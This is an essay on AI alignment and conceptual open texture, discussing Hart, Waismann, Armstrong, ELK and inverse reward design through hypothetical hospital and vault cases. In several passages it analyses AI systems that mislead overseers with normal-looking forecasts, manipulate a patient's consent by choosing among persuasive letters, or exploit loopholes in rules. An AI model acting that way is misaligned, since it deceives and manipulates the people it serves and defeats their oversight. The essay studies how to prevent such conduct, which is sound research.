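The first, which they call bridging, is to find a human content that corresponds to the AI's without being identical to it. The human content might be similar to the AI's or form part of it, as a description of a painting captures some of what the painting shows. Sometimes the two don't overlap at all but play related roles. For example, on one view, "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, whereas "I am in pain" states a fact. These differ in meaning, but a listener who treats one as the other will usually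 understand the speaker well enough.

To connect an AI's concept to the human concept of "harm", Cappelen and Dever would ask whether the AI's concept gets its content from something related to human flourishing. They would also consider people's purpose in distinguishing flourishing lives from non-flourishing ones. Checking whether the two concepts agree on a list of examples is a weaker test, because the AI's concept could agree on every example and still depend on something irrelevant, such as whether patients file complaints.

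A mapping between human concepts and an AI system's concepts can hold for every case people have checked and still fail in a new one. Suppose a hospital's AI system has a category that covers 98 of every 100 events the staff call harm. The hospital could tell the system to avoid everything in that category and accept that the rule misses the other two. A system that searches for efficient plans would then have an incentive to consider plans that cause those remaining harms, because the rule permits them.

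In the second remedy, integration, people acquire the AI's concept. Suppose a system flashes a red light whenever it detects a certain feature, and people introduce the word "gloobish" for that feature. Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways to do this. In semantic deference, the word's definition mentions the system, so "gloobish" means having whatever feature the red light signals. This is easy but provides little understanding, just as someone who knows no Greek could define a word to mean whatever a line of Homer means. In metasemantic deference, people rely on the AI to fix which property the word stands for, but the word just means that property, and only this way makes the concept part of their own language.

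The difference matters for a rule such as "do nothing gloobish". Under semantic deference, the rule forbids whatever the system's detector picks out, so further training that changed the detector would also change what the rule forbids. Under metasemantic deference, the rule would still forbid the original property, and the changed detector would be wrong.

Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether people can defer to an AI in this second way. Deferring to a person may involve respecting them and thinking that they know more about the subject, but it may not make sense to respect an AI system, and the system may not have knowledge in the ordinary sense. People might instead pick up the concept by interacting with the system for long enough, if that is how its words get their meaning.

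If the hospital's staff learn to use "gloobish" as reliably as the system does, the new word might clearly apply to Ana's bracelet. Ana could agree that it applies and still ask whether the hospital had harmed her.

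## The view that new cases must be decided and not discovered

On the decision view, Ana's question about the bracelet has no answer yet. People have never had to use "harm" for a case like hers, and nothing else determines whether the word covers it, so somebody has to decide.

This view is older than AI. Philosophers and lawyers worked it out in the 1940s and 1950s, using examples about a cat and a public park.

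### Waismann's cat

Friedrich Waismann introduced open texture while arguing against a crude form of verificationism, a theory that ties the meaning of a statement to the observations that would prove it. Someone could normally prove the statement "There is a cat next door" by going next door, seeing the animal, stroking it and hearing it purr. But if the animal then grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, one could call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. Waismann thought that nothing in the way people use "cat" settles which description is correct.

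His other well-known example is gold, which seemed to be defined with perfect precision by the characteristic lines in its spectrum. Waismann imagined a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for it, but emits a new kind of radiation. In a passage that Shapiro and Roberts quote, he explains that people limit a concept only in the directions they currently need, for instance to tell gold from alloys, and that nobody can define gold so that "every nook and cranny is blocked against entry of doubt".

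A modern chemist would call the substance gold if its atoms had 79 protons each. But Shapiro and Roberts point out that people classify things for many purposes. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. If a customer orders a gold ring and the jeweler makes it from the radiating metal, counting protons probably won't settle whether the customer got what they ordered.

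*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not properly separating points about meaning from points about knowledge. This is a fair criticism of the cat example. Someone who watches the animal grow may wonder what kind of animal it was all along. A blood test might answer that question, and only the doubt that remains after every test is about what the word "cat" means.

### The vehicle in the park

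Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. A general word must have a core of standard cases, or people could not communicate with it. Around the core is what Hart called a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard ones and lack others. In the penumbra, the person classifying the case must make a decision that is "not dictated to him". Logic can't make this decision, because it shows only what follows once somebody has said whether roller skates are vehicles. Hart did not think such decisions had to be arbitrary, since people can defend or criticize them by appealing to what the law ought to be.

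Hart returned to the park rule in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*. He explains that legislators cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, so their aims are incomplete too. The people who wrote the park rule were thinking of cars, buses and motorcycles, and they chose peace and quiet over letting those in. They never weighed peace and quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, so whoever decides the child's case has to weigh them for the first time. The ruling makes the original aim more definite and incidentally settles what "vehicle" means in this rule.

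Ana's hospital is in the same position. When its managers wrote "without harming anyone", they had presumably weighed savings against injuries, but they had never weighed them against a weekly visit from a nurse, so trying to remember what they meant would not help.

Teaching by example leaves the same gaps. Hart describes a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The son has to guess whether it matters which hand his father used, or that he put the hat under the seat. A written rule that every man must take off his hat still leaves some cases unsettled. In those cases, the rule's clear instances are only examples too, and somebody has to judge whether the new case resembles them closely enough in the ways that matter. Rules about how to interpret rules don't solve this, because they also use general words.

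Legislators could try to settle every case beforehand, for example by declaring that anything with wheels and a motor is a vehicle. This makes the rule predictable, but it would also keep out electric wheelchairs. Hart objected that such definitions settle future cases "in the dark". He thought how much to settle beforehand should depend on the subject. A rule against killing works well because very few circumstances change how people see a killing, so legislators can list most of the exceptions. For a "fair rate" or a "safe system" of work, a legislature may do better to state the standard and let a body that knows the industry fill in the details. An AI system's principal might likewise need to make few later rulings about "kill nobody" but many about "treat every patient fairly".

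Waismann's examples are bizarre, while Hart's are ordinary. Zeifert (2020), in *Rethinking Hart*, attributes this difference to where each man started. Waismann started with a thing and asked what to call it, and people can nearly always find a name unless the thing is very strange. Hart started with a word in a rule and asked what it covered, so even a small departure from the standard case can raise a doubt. Instructions to AI systems also start with the word, so a system can reach an unsettled case without producing anything as strange as Waismann's giant cat.

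The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that Hart had conceded too little. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Fuller's claim that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself, even in the core. His counterexample was a military truck in working order that local patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car is, yet few people would want the rule to keep it out. One can accept this and still hold that the word "vehicle" has a core of clear cases, because the word clearly applies to the truck even though applying it there doesn't serve the rule's purpose. The decision is then whether to enforce the rule.

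### Boundaries that nobody can know

The philosopher Timothy Williamson denies that vague words leave anything open. According to his *Précis of "Vagueness"*, a vague sentence about a borderline case is either true or false, and we cannot know which. If someone removes grains from a heap one at a time, it stops being a heap at one particular grain. *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order* describes this position as the view that a language has exactly one correct sharp interpretation.

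This view's main attraction is that it preserves ordinary logic. "Either this is a heap or it isn't" stays true however many grains there are, and nobody has to invent a third status between true and false. But it is hard to explain what could put the boundary at 4,317 grains and not 4,318. Williamson answers that the boundary depends on how people use the word, in a way too complicated to trace. If they had used "heap" slightly differently, the boundary would have moved without anyone noticing, so a person who named the right number would only have been lucky. Critics reply that this doesn't really explain why we can't know.

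Williamson's theory is about vagueness, but one could extend it to open texture and hold that the bracelet either harmed Ana or did not. The hospital would still have to act without knowing which. Williamson calls borderline cases "unavoidable ignorance", so he and Hart agree that nobody can look up the answer.

Williamson would say a ruling that the bracelet harmed Ana might be false, though nobody would ever find out. But Hart would say the ruling could be foolish or unfair, not wrong about the existing meaning of "harm", because that meaning did not cover the case.

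The two views also differ about what an AI system's uncertainty would mean. Suppose the SmartVault's reporter gives a 50 percent chance that the diamond, now ground to dust, is still in the vault. On Williamson's view, this could be a sensible estimate of a hidden truth. On the decision view, there is no such truth, and the reporter could at most predict how the owner will rule.

If people cannot find the boundaries because they cannot track usage finely enough, a system with a record of billions of uses might find some of them. A few cases that seemed to need a decision would then need only translation. But the owner probably wouldn't care. Suppose the system reports that, given how English speakers use the word, a crushed diamond stops being a diamond when its largest piece is smaller than 0.31 millimeters. An owner who wanted to wear the stone would be no happier to learn that the largest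 piece measures 0.32 millimeters. The owner therefore has good reason to draw another boundary, even if the hidden one exists.

### Armstrong on splintered concepts

Stuart Armstrong, who devised the story of the chief executive and the teddy bears, brought a related account into AI alignment. In his account, most concepts are bundles of features that usually go together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses death as an example. Before the 20th century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because a person whose heart had stopped also became permanently unresponsive and began to decay. Heart surgery then made it possible for a heart to stop without these other changes following. A police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for causing multiple deaths. Doctors now generally define death as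 brain death, and if they ever learn to rebuild brains, they will need another definition.

Armstrong calls this kind of breakdown model splintering. If a goal depends on the broken concept, the goal breaks down too, which is value splintering. An AI system told to prevent deaths would have this problem. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend a concept to cases where it has broken down while keeping as much of its meaning as possible, and value extrapolation is the same attempt for a value or goal.

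These breaks vary greatly in size. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong puts a car painted a new color at one end of the range, since everyone knows it is still a car. At the other end are changes of ontology where it is unclear what to do. Some concepts have one obvious successor. Physicists' concept of energy changed slightly with relativity, but the new concept clearly continues the old one. Temperature has two successors, one in physics and one in the study of how people feel heat and cold. The air and fire of ancient Greek physics have no real successor as elements.

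The translation view could handle the case of energy, and the convergence view could explain why there was only one good way to extend the concept. With temperature, someone has to decide which later concept an old instruction was about. "Keep the room at a comfortable temperature" is about how people feel, while "store the vaccine at a low temperature" is about physics. The choice is easy here because the purposes are obvious, but it can't be made from the word "temperature" alone.

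Armstrong's group has tested part of this idea on images. In one task, the training images have "happy" written on every smiling face and "sad" on every unsmiling one, so a system could be sorting by expression or by word. When it sees a smiling face marked "sad", it should detect that the two features no longer match and produce both candidates for what its trainers wanted.

A simpler task uses images of two handwritten digits, one above the other, and in the training images both are zeros or both are ones. People see two features that could sort these images, the top digit and the bottom digit, but there are hundreds, because even the upper left curve of one zero is enough. Armstrong found that new, unlabeled images show which features are worth considering. If some have a zero above a one, the useful question is whether the top or the bottom digit determines the label. If some combine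 the left half of one digit with the right half of another, different questions arise. The new images therefore help identify questions that the old labels leave open, but they don't determine the answers.

### Better and worse ways to extend a value

Armstrong says there is no "true essence of human value" for an AI system to find. People have pieces of values they formed in particular situations, and these pieces contradict one another when anyone tries to make them precise or apply them more widely. In *Beyond the human training distribution*, he calls the extended values under-defined but not undefined. People who meet a strange moral case can usually reach a decision that isn't stupid, though it may depend on how they heard about the case and which analogy occurred to them first.

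His favorite example is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The people who wrote those words did not intend that result, but Armstrong sees a fairly straight path to it and counts it as a success. Most readers will agree, but they are judging by values that the change itself helped to form, and an opponent of women's suffrage would have called it a corruption of the original idea. Armstrong acknowledges that judging whether an extension is good depends on human values, which also have to be extended.

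His partial answer for cases where several extensions seem reasonable is to be conservative and choose plans that do fairly well on all of them. One rough method is to add the logarithms of the scores. Suppose a system is unsure how to balance liberty against freedom from pain. One plan scores 95 on liberty and 1 on freedom from pain, and another scores 50 and 40. Adding the raw scores puts the first plan ahead, 96 to 90. With natural logarithms, the totals are about 4.6 and 7.6, so the second plan is well ahead, because a very low score on either value greatly reduces the total. In Ana's case, this method might favor keeping the bracelet and adding a monthly visit.

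Daniel Filan, the interviewer, pointed out that this fails when two extensions are exact opposites. Suppose somebody wants a high bank balance. One extension is that they always will, and another is that they will want a low balance once the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps growing, reaches a certain length. After that point, no plan does well on both. Armstrong replied that a system should ignore sudden reversals unless something in the person's behavior suggests one, just as scientists ignore the possibility that a law of nature will reverse tomorrow for no reason. This is close to Lewis's reason for preferring addition to quaddition. Armstrong's reply rules out the blockchain extension, but it doesn't decide between Ana's two baselines, since people's use of "harm" gives some support to both.

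Armstrong and Hart differ most over who should decide. In Hart's account, an official makes the choice and takes responsibility for it. Armstrong regards asking a human as a stopgap for current systems. In the long run, he would have the AI extend people's values itself, guided by an idealized form of human feedback or by people's preferences about what their preferences should be. He also thinks that choosing among the candidates may be easier than making sure they include a good one. He told Filan that no theory shows that this must succeed or that it must fail.

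### From a few safe answers to all of them

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Flint and co-authors tried to show that one kind of automatic extension cannot work. They were responding to the ELK report, and they began by supposing that somebody had solved its problem. A method takes a predictor and a set of easy cases that people have labeled correctly, and it produces a reporter that answers a yes-or-no question such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The method has to guarantee two things about the reporter:

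- It is conservative, meaning that it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no". It may wrongly answer "no".
- It is helpful, meaning that it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Either guarantee is trivial without the other. A reporter that always answers "no" is conservative, and one that always answers "yes" is helpful. Together they allow the following procedure:

1. People label the easy cases, E₀, and the method produces a reporter.
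2. The reporter answers "yes" in at least one case outside E₀. Because it is conservative, that answer must be right.
3. The developers add every such case to the easy cases, which gives a larger set, E₁.
4. They train a new predictor, perhaps on sound instead of video, and apply the method to E₁. The new reporter answers "yes" in at least one case outside E₁, and again it must be right.
5. They combine the reporters, so that the answer is "yes" if any of them says so. The combination never gives a false "yes" either.
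6. They repeat steps 3 to 5.

If there are 1,000 cases and 100 are easy, the developers need at most 900 rounds. They can run out of new answers only when no remaining case has "yes" as its true answer, so "no" is correct for all of them. A method guaranteed to go a single step beyond the easy cases would therefore eventually answer every case correctly.

The argument assumes that the developers can always find another predictor whose internal activity contains something simple that a reporter can use. It also doesn't show that the process ends when there are infinitely many cases. A commenter illustrated this with another of the argument's examples, a reporter that judges whether Hungarian essays are about astrology. Suppose the easy essays all have fewer than 100,000 characters, and each round teaches the reporter only to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. Every round solves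 new cases, but even after endless rounds the reporter can't judge an essay with 100,000 characters of actual text.

### The pilot and the dog

Flint and co-authors find the end point of this process implausible because of how people revise their concepts. One of them attended a paragliding event whose organizers distinguished licensed from unlicensed pilots for legal and practical reasons. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the required license. The organizers could have adjusted their categories in several sensible ways, and they chose one based on their goals.

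A reporter that had reached the end of the process would have to handle every such case as the people concerned would want, which would require knowing what they cared about. But the developers had deliberately collected only answers to factual questions, so Flint and co-authors ask where the information about values could come from.

One could tell the reporter to stop before it reaches cases where people would revise their concepts. The researchers reply that knowing when to stop also requires knowing people's values. In their example, a surgical robot finds a plan that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, and the dog looks healthy. But many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and the mirrored dog starves because it cannot digest any food on Earth. An owner who had never heard of this property of molecules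 would find nothing wrong even with an autopsy.

Turning the dog around or carrying it across the room does no harm, and neither does turning a diamond into its mirror image. So the reporter can't determine from geometry alone which changes go too far. It needs information about what people want, which includes a dog living and eating but nothing of the kind for a diamond.

Neither example is quite an unsettled case. The visiting pilot clearly had no valid license, and the open question was whether the distinction still served its purpose. The dog's owner mainly lacks a fact, which is whether the dog will be able to eat. An owner who knew the answer would reject the plan without having to revise the meaning of "healthy". The dog example shows that a reporter can mislead its owner badly by treating an unfamiliar change as a familiar one. It is weaker evidence that the reporter needs a separate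 source of information about values, because ordinary labels for "healthy" would probably include some dogs that were sick because they could not eat.

Flint and co-authors suspect that a formal impossibility result exists, but they did not find one. Such a result would rule out only a mechanical method that starts from a limited set of easy cases and comes with a guarantee. It would not rule out machines learning, or people coming to understand an AI system's model by studying it piece by piece.

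### Whether the set of cases stays the same

Several readers disputed the argument. One objected that the researchers change what they mean by the set of cases partway through. At first, the set contains only cases where the question has an objective answer, and developers may exclude awkward ones such as a diamond ground to dust. But when the researchers later discuss what the final reporter would have to know, they have in mind cases that the original definition excludes, because the meaning of the question depends on people's values.

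The objection is serious. If the set contains only settled cases, the final reporter answers a great many factual questions correctly. That is remarkable, but it requires no knowledge of what anyone would decide. If the set also contains unsettled cases, no answer to them is true, and "conservative" has no clear meaning for them. It would also be very odd to assume that developers can always find a predictor whose internal activity reveals the right answer.

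It is still hard to tell which cases belong in the set. People could exclude the dust because they had thought of it, but they can't exclude plans that nobody has imagined. Flint and co-authors can therefore argue that a reporter needs some knowledge of values just to recognize that a case is not settled. Others reply that a reporter can leave unclear cases unanswered without knowing exactly where the boundary lies. The restraint view builds on this idea.

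### Whether repetition can add information

Other readers objected that repetition cannot create information. The labels added in the second round come from a reporter that the method built from the first round's labels and the predictor. If those labels and the predictor are enough to establish the new answers, a good method could have worked them out in the first round. Otherwise, the new labels are guesses, and training on them adds no evidence.

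Treating guesses as facts also lets mistakes accumulate. If each round has a 99.9 percent chance of adding only correct labels, independently of the others, the chance that 1,000 rounds all do so is about 37 percent. Flint and co-authors suggested making each round safer by training several reporters on different sensors and accepting a "yes" only when they all agree. This helps if the reporters make different mistakes, but a wrong "yes" would still be accepted if a plan fools all of them for the same reason.

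The researchers largely accept the point about information. They described the repeated procedure to show that the two guarantees lead to an absurd result, not as something to build, and they share the intuition that repetition shouldn't work. But they say the rounds might be a slow way of working out what the first labels already implied. The important question is how much those labels imply, and the objection doesn't answer it.

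Another reader suggested a more direct argument. Imagine two worlds in which all the easy cases have the same labels but some harder case has different right answers. A reporter given only the easy cases can't distinguish the two worlds, so to be safe it must answer "no" to the harder case in both. Flint and co-authors worried that this argument proves too much, since it would also seem to show that nobody can learn to tell cats from dogs from pictures. People and machines do learn this in practice, without a guarantee, by relying on new cats to resemble the old ones in the ways that matter.

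*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this point for a particular class of models. Two models that agree on all the observed conditions are guaranteed to agree on new ones only under structural assumptions that connect the new conditions to the observed ones. Examples that vary in only some directions can still fix the concept along those directions.

In the paragliding event, suppose every pilot in the training data is either both licensed and experienced or neither. The data then show how to treat those two groups, but not whether the license or the experience matters. A system could detect this ambiguity and decline to classify the visitor. But it would still have to assume that the relevant features are licenses and experience rather than, say, names, even if all the unlicensed pilots happened to be called John, Sarah or Kelly.

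Information about values can enter through the assumptions as well as the labels. Armstrong gives the example of a programmer whose clickbait filter treats articles in the form of lists as suspicious. The rule refers only to the article's form, but the programmer chose it because of a judgment about what is bad for readers. A method for extending concepts could contain many such judgments, including some its designers never noticed making.

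Today's language models have another source of information, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of people arguing about what they value. Flint and co-authors imagined a reporter that learned from a narrow set of factual answers. Their question about where the information comes from is therefore easier to answer for a language model, but nobody has shown that such a model would meet their two guarantees.

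A system that knows a great deal about people's values might be able to predict how the hospital's board would rule on the bracelet. But if Armstrong is right that such judgments can depend on which analogy comes first, the ruling may depend on how the system presents the case, just as Maria's answer depended on which letter it sent. The board might rule that nobody harmed Ana if it first compares the visits to a canceled subscription, but rule the other way if it first thinks of a friend who stopped calling.

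## The view that AI should keep to plans where the words clearly apply

If the board's ruling on Ana's bracelet depends on which comparison comes first, the system might do better to choose a plan that doesn't need a ruling. A hospital can usually cut costs in several ways, some of which harm nobody on anyone's understanding of the word. On the restraint view, an AI system should choose among those plans and avoid the ones where it's unclear whether anyone is harmed. People who still want to settle what "harm" covers can take their time, because the system can act without an answer.

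### Why unclear cases might not need answers

Christiano and colleagues limited their work on ELK to clear-cut questions, or narrow elicitation, partly to start with the easier problem. They also think there is a good chance that answers to such questions are all anyone needs to use powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. And if the world is going well, it should be clear that people are alive, healthy and happy. Once that is ambiguous, "something has already gone wrong", so a system can treat "unclear" much like "no".

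This view is convincing for large disasters, but less so for medicine. When doctors still defined death as the heart stopping, open-heart surgery made it unclear whether the patient was alive, so a system that refused every such plan would have refused the surgery. It is also unclear whether the bracelet harms Ana, although nothing terrible has happened to her. Uncertainty about whether a word applies is a reason to be careful, but the plan may still be good.

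### Asking how things came to look normal

The SmartVault's owner judges plans by forecast videos, but more than one history would produce the same video of happy people. In the most obvious one, the AI met their needs, they went on with their lives, and a working camera recorded them. Alternatively, someone might have put a moving picture in front of the camera, built machines that look like people, or trained actors to seem happy. The original people might also still be there, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

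In all these histories, the scene looks normal only because someone worked to make it look normal. A video could show almost anything, so Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to explain *why* things look as they do, or at least to distinguish the ordinary explanation from the others, which it doesn't have to describe. If someone has kidnapped a man and replaced him with a double, the reporter could even say the likeness is a coincidence, since that still tells the owner that this isn't the same man a day later.

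Their example of a chair shows how this avoids an unsettled question. Suppose an AI models the world as fields that never stop changing, and someone asks whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. The AI should say yes, even if nothing in its own model stays the same, because "it's the same chair" is how people explain why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05. Now suppose someone replaced the chair within that minute, one tiny piece at a time. People might never agree on whether the result is the same chair. But it looks the same because somebody chose matching pieces, so it would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

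The answers about miasma follow this pattern too, since they depend on what made the guests ill.

In another example, someone asks an AI to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch. Nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so the three researchers would ask where the object came from, starting with whether it grew on a strawberry plant. The AI might have built the plant as well, so they would also ask whether the plant grew from a seed, and whether that seed came from another plant. If each answer is yes, the chain eventually reaches a plant that was alive before the AI did anything unusual, and that plant was undoubtedly a strawberry plant. An owner who insists on this kind of history never has to decide whether an assembled strawberry is real, but gives up assembled strawberries that may taste just as good.

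The method is designed to allow some strange events. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. Even if a tiny machine in his brain tipped a neuron toward 7, the researchers would accept "chance" as the explanation, because people have no better account of such choices and know little about the chemistry of neurons. If Alice instead asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris", people can explain his answer by saying that he knows it and is inclined to give it honestly. But if a machine has replaced the part of his brain responsible for this and is producing the word for him, the reporter must not say that he answered because he learned it at school.

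Tracing causes works best when a plan looks normal but does something strange. It doesn't help much in Ana's case, where the hospital bought a bracelet and the nurse stopped coming, because everyone understands both steps.

### Leaving the hard questions to later selves

A system that answers only clear questions still needs some way to choose between plans whose effects reach far into the future. Christiano and colleagues suggest a form of indirect normativity, which means defining a goal through a process for working out what to want, without stating the goal itself. In a simplified version:

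1. The AI considers many possible futures. Its principal looks at the people in them who could take over her decisions, usually versions of herself a day later, and picks one.
2. She judges only what happened during that day. If the version of her behind a locked door got dinner and the version behind an unlocked door missed a meal, she would probably pick the first.
3. The person she picked chooses a successor in the same way, and so on for a very long time. These people don't exist yet, so the AI predicts their choices.
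4. The AI takes the action that it expects the last person in the chain to like best.

Each person in the chain answers questions she can understand. Today's principal might have no idea whether some alien form of life matters morally, but a successor many steps later might have developed the concepts to decide. The AI can keep people safe and gather resources for them to use later without predicting that decision in any detail, because whatever people conclude, they will presumably want to be alive and able to act on it.

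An AI might find it easier to make future people pleased with the result than to produce a good result. To prevent this, the researchers would have a person in one possible future judge a different future, so that making people easy to please doesn't raise their own future's score.

Small errors at each step could still lead the chain somewhere bad. The researchers reply that people already run this risk, since everyone entrusts their life to the person they will be tomorrow. That is a fair reply about the risk itself. But both the reply and the whole proposal depend on the assumption that keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, even while an AI pursues complicated plans.

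### Events that people have no words for

An AI might also do things that no human question could describe. Christiano has argued that this is probably less of a problem than it seems, because events we can't understand are harmful only if they have consequences we can understand. For example, if an AI builds tiny machines that fit no human concept and that are going to kill people, "people will die" still describes what is wrong. Christiano calls this view tentative, and it assumes that people have AI help about as capable as whatever they face.

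The argument is hardest to defend when the machines affect how people think, because it relies on people discovering later what they care about. Suppose the machines slightly bias events in people's brains that would otherwise be random, until people decide to devote themselves to making paperclips, though no single event looks suspicious. Christiano replies that people can still describe the bias in ordinary words, as events that should be random all favoring paperclips. An AI that caused this, or that could prevent it, must have reasoned about how the machines connect to the paperclips, and people need access to that reasoning more than they need the concept of the machines.

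Narrow elicitation doesn't provide this access, because it doesn't distinguish chance from a clever plan that works for reasons nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose an indirect check. In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips picks a ten-second advertisement for you to watch, and five years later you think paperclips are wonderful. You could examine those five years and find nothing wrong. But beforehand you had no strong preference about which of many advertisements to watch, and after almost any of the others you would have thought a world full of paperclips was a bad outcome. This comparison shows your conclusion is unusual, even if nobody finds out how the advertisement worked.

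One can apply this to Maria, whom a system persuaded to join a drug trial by choosing among thousands of honest letters. Suppose it drafted 4,000, and any one of 600 would have led her to sign. If she had no reason beforehand to prefer one letter to another, her typical answer was no, and she said yes because the system searched for a letter that would persuade her. The hospital can conclude this without deciding whether she agreed "voluntarily".

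But the figure of 600 in 4,000 depends on which letters one counts. If most of the drafts were dull, most would have failed however good the trial was. The three researchers describe a similar failure in their own method. Suppose people slowly lose their minds in almost any atmosphere except the one they are used to. A comparison across all possible atmospheres would then make sanity look suspicious, because madness would be the typical result. The researchers would overrule the comparison when one situation is clearly closest to the conditions people are adapted to. They would not simply trust whatever happens by default, since that might include somebody else's manipulation.

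Christiano's argument passes the test in one respect, because people can describe the influence's effect. But to recognize that effect as a problem, they need a standard for normal thinking, which will also have unclear cases. The method also needs the AI to report what people would have concluded in situations that never arise, and a solution to ELK may not provide that.

### Treating the stated goal as evidence

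A system can also be cautious without answering any questions. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so her reward function, the formula that scores what the robot does, favors short routes and penalizes grass. The robot then reaches lava. The formula has no sensible value for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive in.

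The researchers propose that the robot treat Alice's formula as evidence about what she wants, and interpret it in light of the situations she wrote it for. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote down, *w*\* the weights that would express what she really wants, and M̃ the training environment. They assume that

P(w̃ | *w*\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[*w*\* · φ(ξ)])

Here ξ is a route the robot takes in training when it follows Alice's formula, φ(ξ) counts what it meets on the way, such as squares of grass, and β measures how good Alice is at writing formulas. Alice is more likely to write a formula if it leads to behavior she actually likes in the training environment. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer how likely each possible *w*\* is. An exact calculation is impractical because it involves every formula Alice could have written. One approximation is for the robot to assume that Alice showed it the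 training route β times.

There was no lava in training, so the weight on lava made no difference there. Her formula is therefore equally good evidence for every possible value of that weight, and the robot treats the weight as unknown.

Knowing this helps only if the robot also plans cautiously. Suppose the robot gains 20 points for reaching the target and loses 1 for each square of dirt it crosses. The long route crosses nine squares of dirt, while the short one crosses four of dirt and one of lava. The robot considers three values for lava, all equally likely.

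| What a square of lava is worth | Score of short route | Score of long route |
|---|---|---|
| −101 | −85 | 11 |
| −1 | 15 | 11 |
| +99 | 115 | 11 |
| Average | 15 | 11 |

A robot that chooses the route with the best average score drives through the lava, as it would if it had no uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell's robot compares the worst score for each route, −85 through the lava and 11 around it, so it takes the detour.

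Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps where 5 percent of the squares were lava. In simple versions, the cautious robot reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. It could still avoid the lava when the reward depended directly on those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had to put lava into one of these old categories, which hid that lava was new.

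Another test is closer to the problem of unsettled words. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the new map, one sensor classified some squares as grass while the other classified them as the target. The robot could not tell from training which sensor's readings matched Alice's goal, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognized.

Alice would say at once that she doesn't want her robot in lava. But the robot can't tell whether she has an answer she forgot to give or has no answer, and the cautious plan is the same either way. This is an advantage of restraint, since the other views require somebody to work out which kind of failure has occurred.

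The researchers acknowledge that, with this method, the robot would also have avoided the new square if it had been a giant pot of gold worth 99 points. They expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions, so the designer would still have to decide the new case.

Worst-case planning also needs a baseline, because a score is only bad compared with something else. The researchers tried several. If the robot compares each route with staying where it is, it tends to stay there when it is very unsure. In their tests, it did best when it compared new routes with the average outcome in training, probably because the new maps were so similar to the old ones. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, also lists comparison with a baseline among the ways to plan cautiously. The choice of baseline caused the disagreement about Ana, and the method meant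 to avoid such disagreements still requires that choice.

### Requiring every reading to agree

A stricter rule applies directly to the words of an instruction and allows the AI to carry out a plan only if the plan meets the goal on every acceptable reading of those words. Philosophers of vagueness have a similar idea, that a sentence counts as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise.

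Suppose Ana's hospital accepts three readings of "harm" and its system has found two plans. The first replaces the nurse's weekly visits with the bracelet. The second combines the bracelet with a visit every other week. The table uses the same welfare scale as before.

| Reading of "harm" | Bracelet alone | Bracelet and a visit every other week |
|---|---|---|
| Worse off overall than with no care (40) | 55, no harm | 72, no harm |
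| Worse off overall than with weekly visits (70) | 55, harm | 72, no harm |
| More likely to need a hospital bed within a year than with weekly visits (20 percent) | 12 percent, no harm | 11 percent, no harm |

The bracelet alone passes on two of the three readings, so a majority vote would allow it. The rule excludes it and allows the second plan, which combines the bracelet with visits. If a visit costs $100 and the bracelet costs $1,000 a year, weekly visits cost $5,200 a year and the combination costs $3,600. The hospital therefore saves $1,600 a year per patient instead of the $4,200 it would save with the bracelet alone. In return, nobody has to find out or decide which reading is right, and Ana has no complaint under any of them.

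Armstrong's method of adding logarithms still lets a very high score on one reading make up for a low score on another, which the strict rule never allows.

Which plans pass depends on the list of acceptable readings. Suppose the list includes "worse off than under the best plan the system could find", and that plan would put Ana at 90. Both plans then fail, and so does keeping the weekly visits. If the added reading is instead "loses anything she valued", the second plan fails because she loses half her visits. Adding readings makes the rule safer, but eventually no plan passes and the hospital needs a fallback, such as carrying on as before. The hospital must also decide which readings are acceptable. This is easier than choosing a single meaning, because people who disagree about the right reading may still agree that three of them are reasonable. But if the list omits a reading that matters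 to Ana, the rule could approve a plan that leaves her worse off in that sense.

### Whether a system can tell when a word has run out

Flint and co-authors, who gave the example of the mirror-imaged dog, argue that a system can't determine when to stop extending a concept unless it already has information about what people value. If they are right, a system that keeps to plans where the words clearly apply still needs the information that this restraint was supposed to make unnecessary.

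One reply is that the system doesn't have to know where a concept stops applying. Someone who has to build a heap of sand can use ten million grains without asking how few would be enough. Similarly, a reporter could answer "yes", "no" or "unclear", and a planner could look for a plan that gets a plain "yes". The owner of the SmartVault doesn't need to decide whether diamond dust counts as the diamond if some other plan leaves the stone whole on its pedestal. Only a wrong "yes" is dangerous, because a wrong "unclear" just makes the owner lose a plan that would have been fine.

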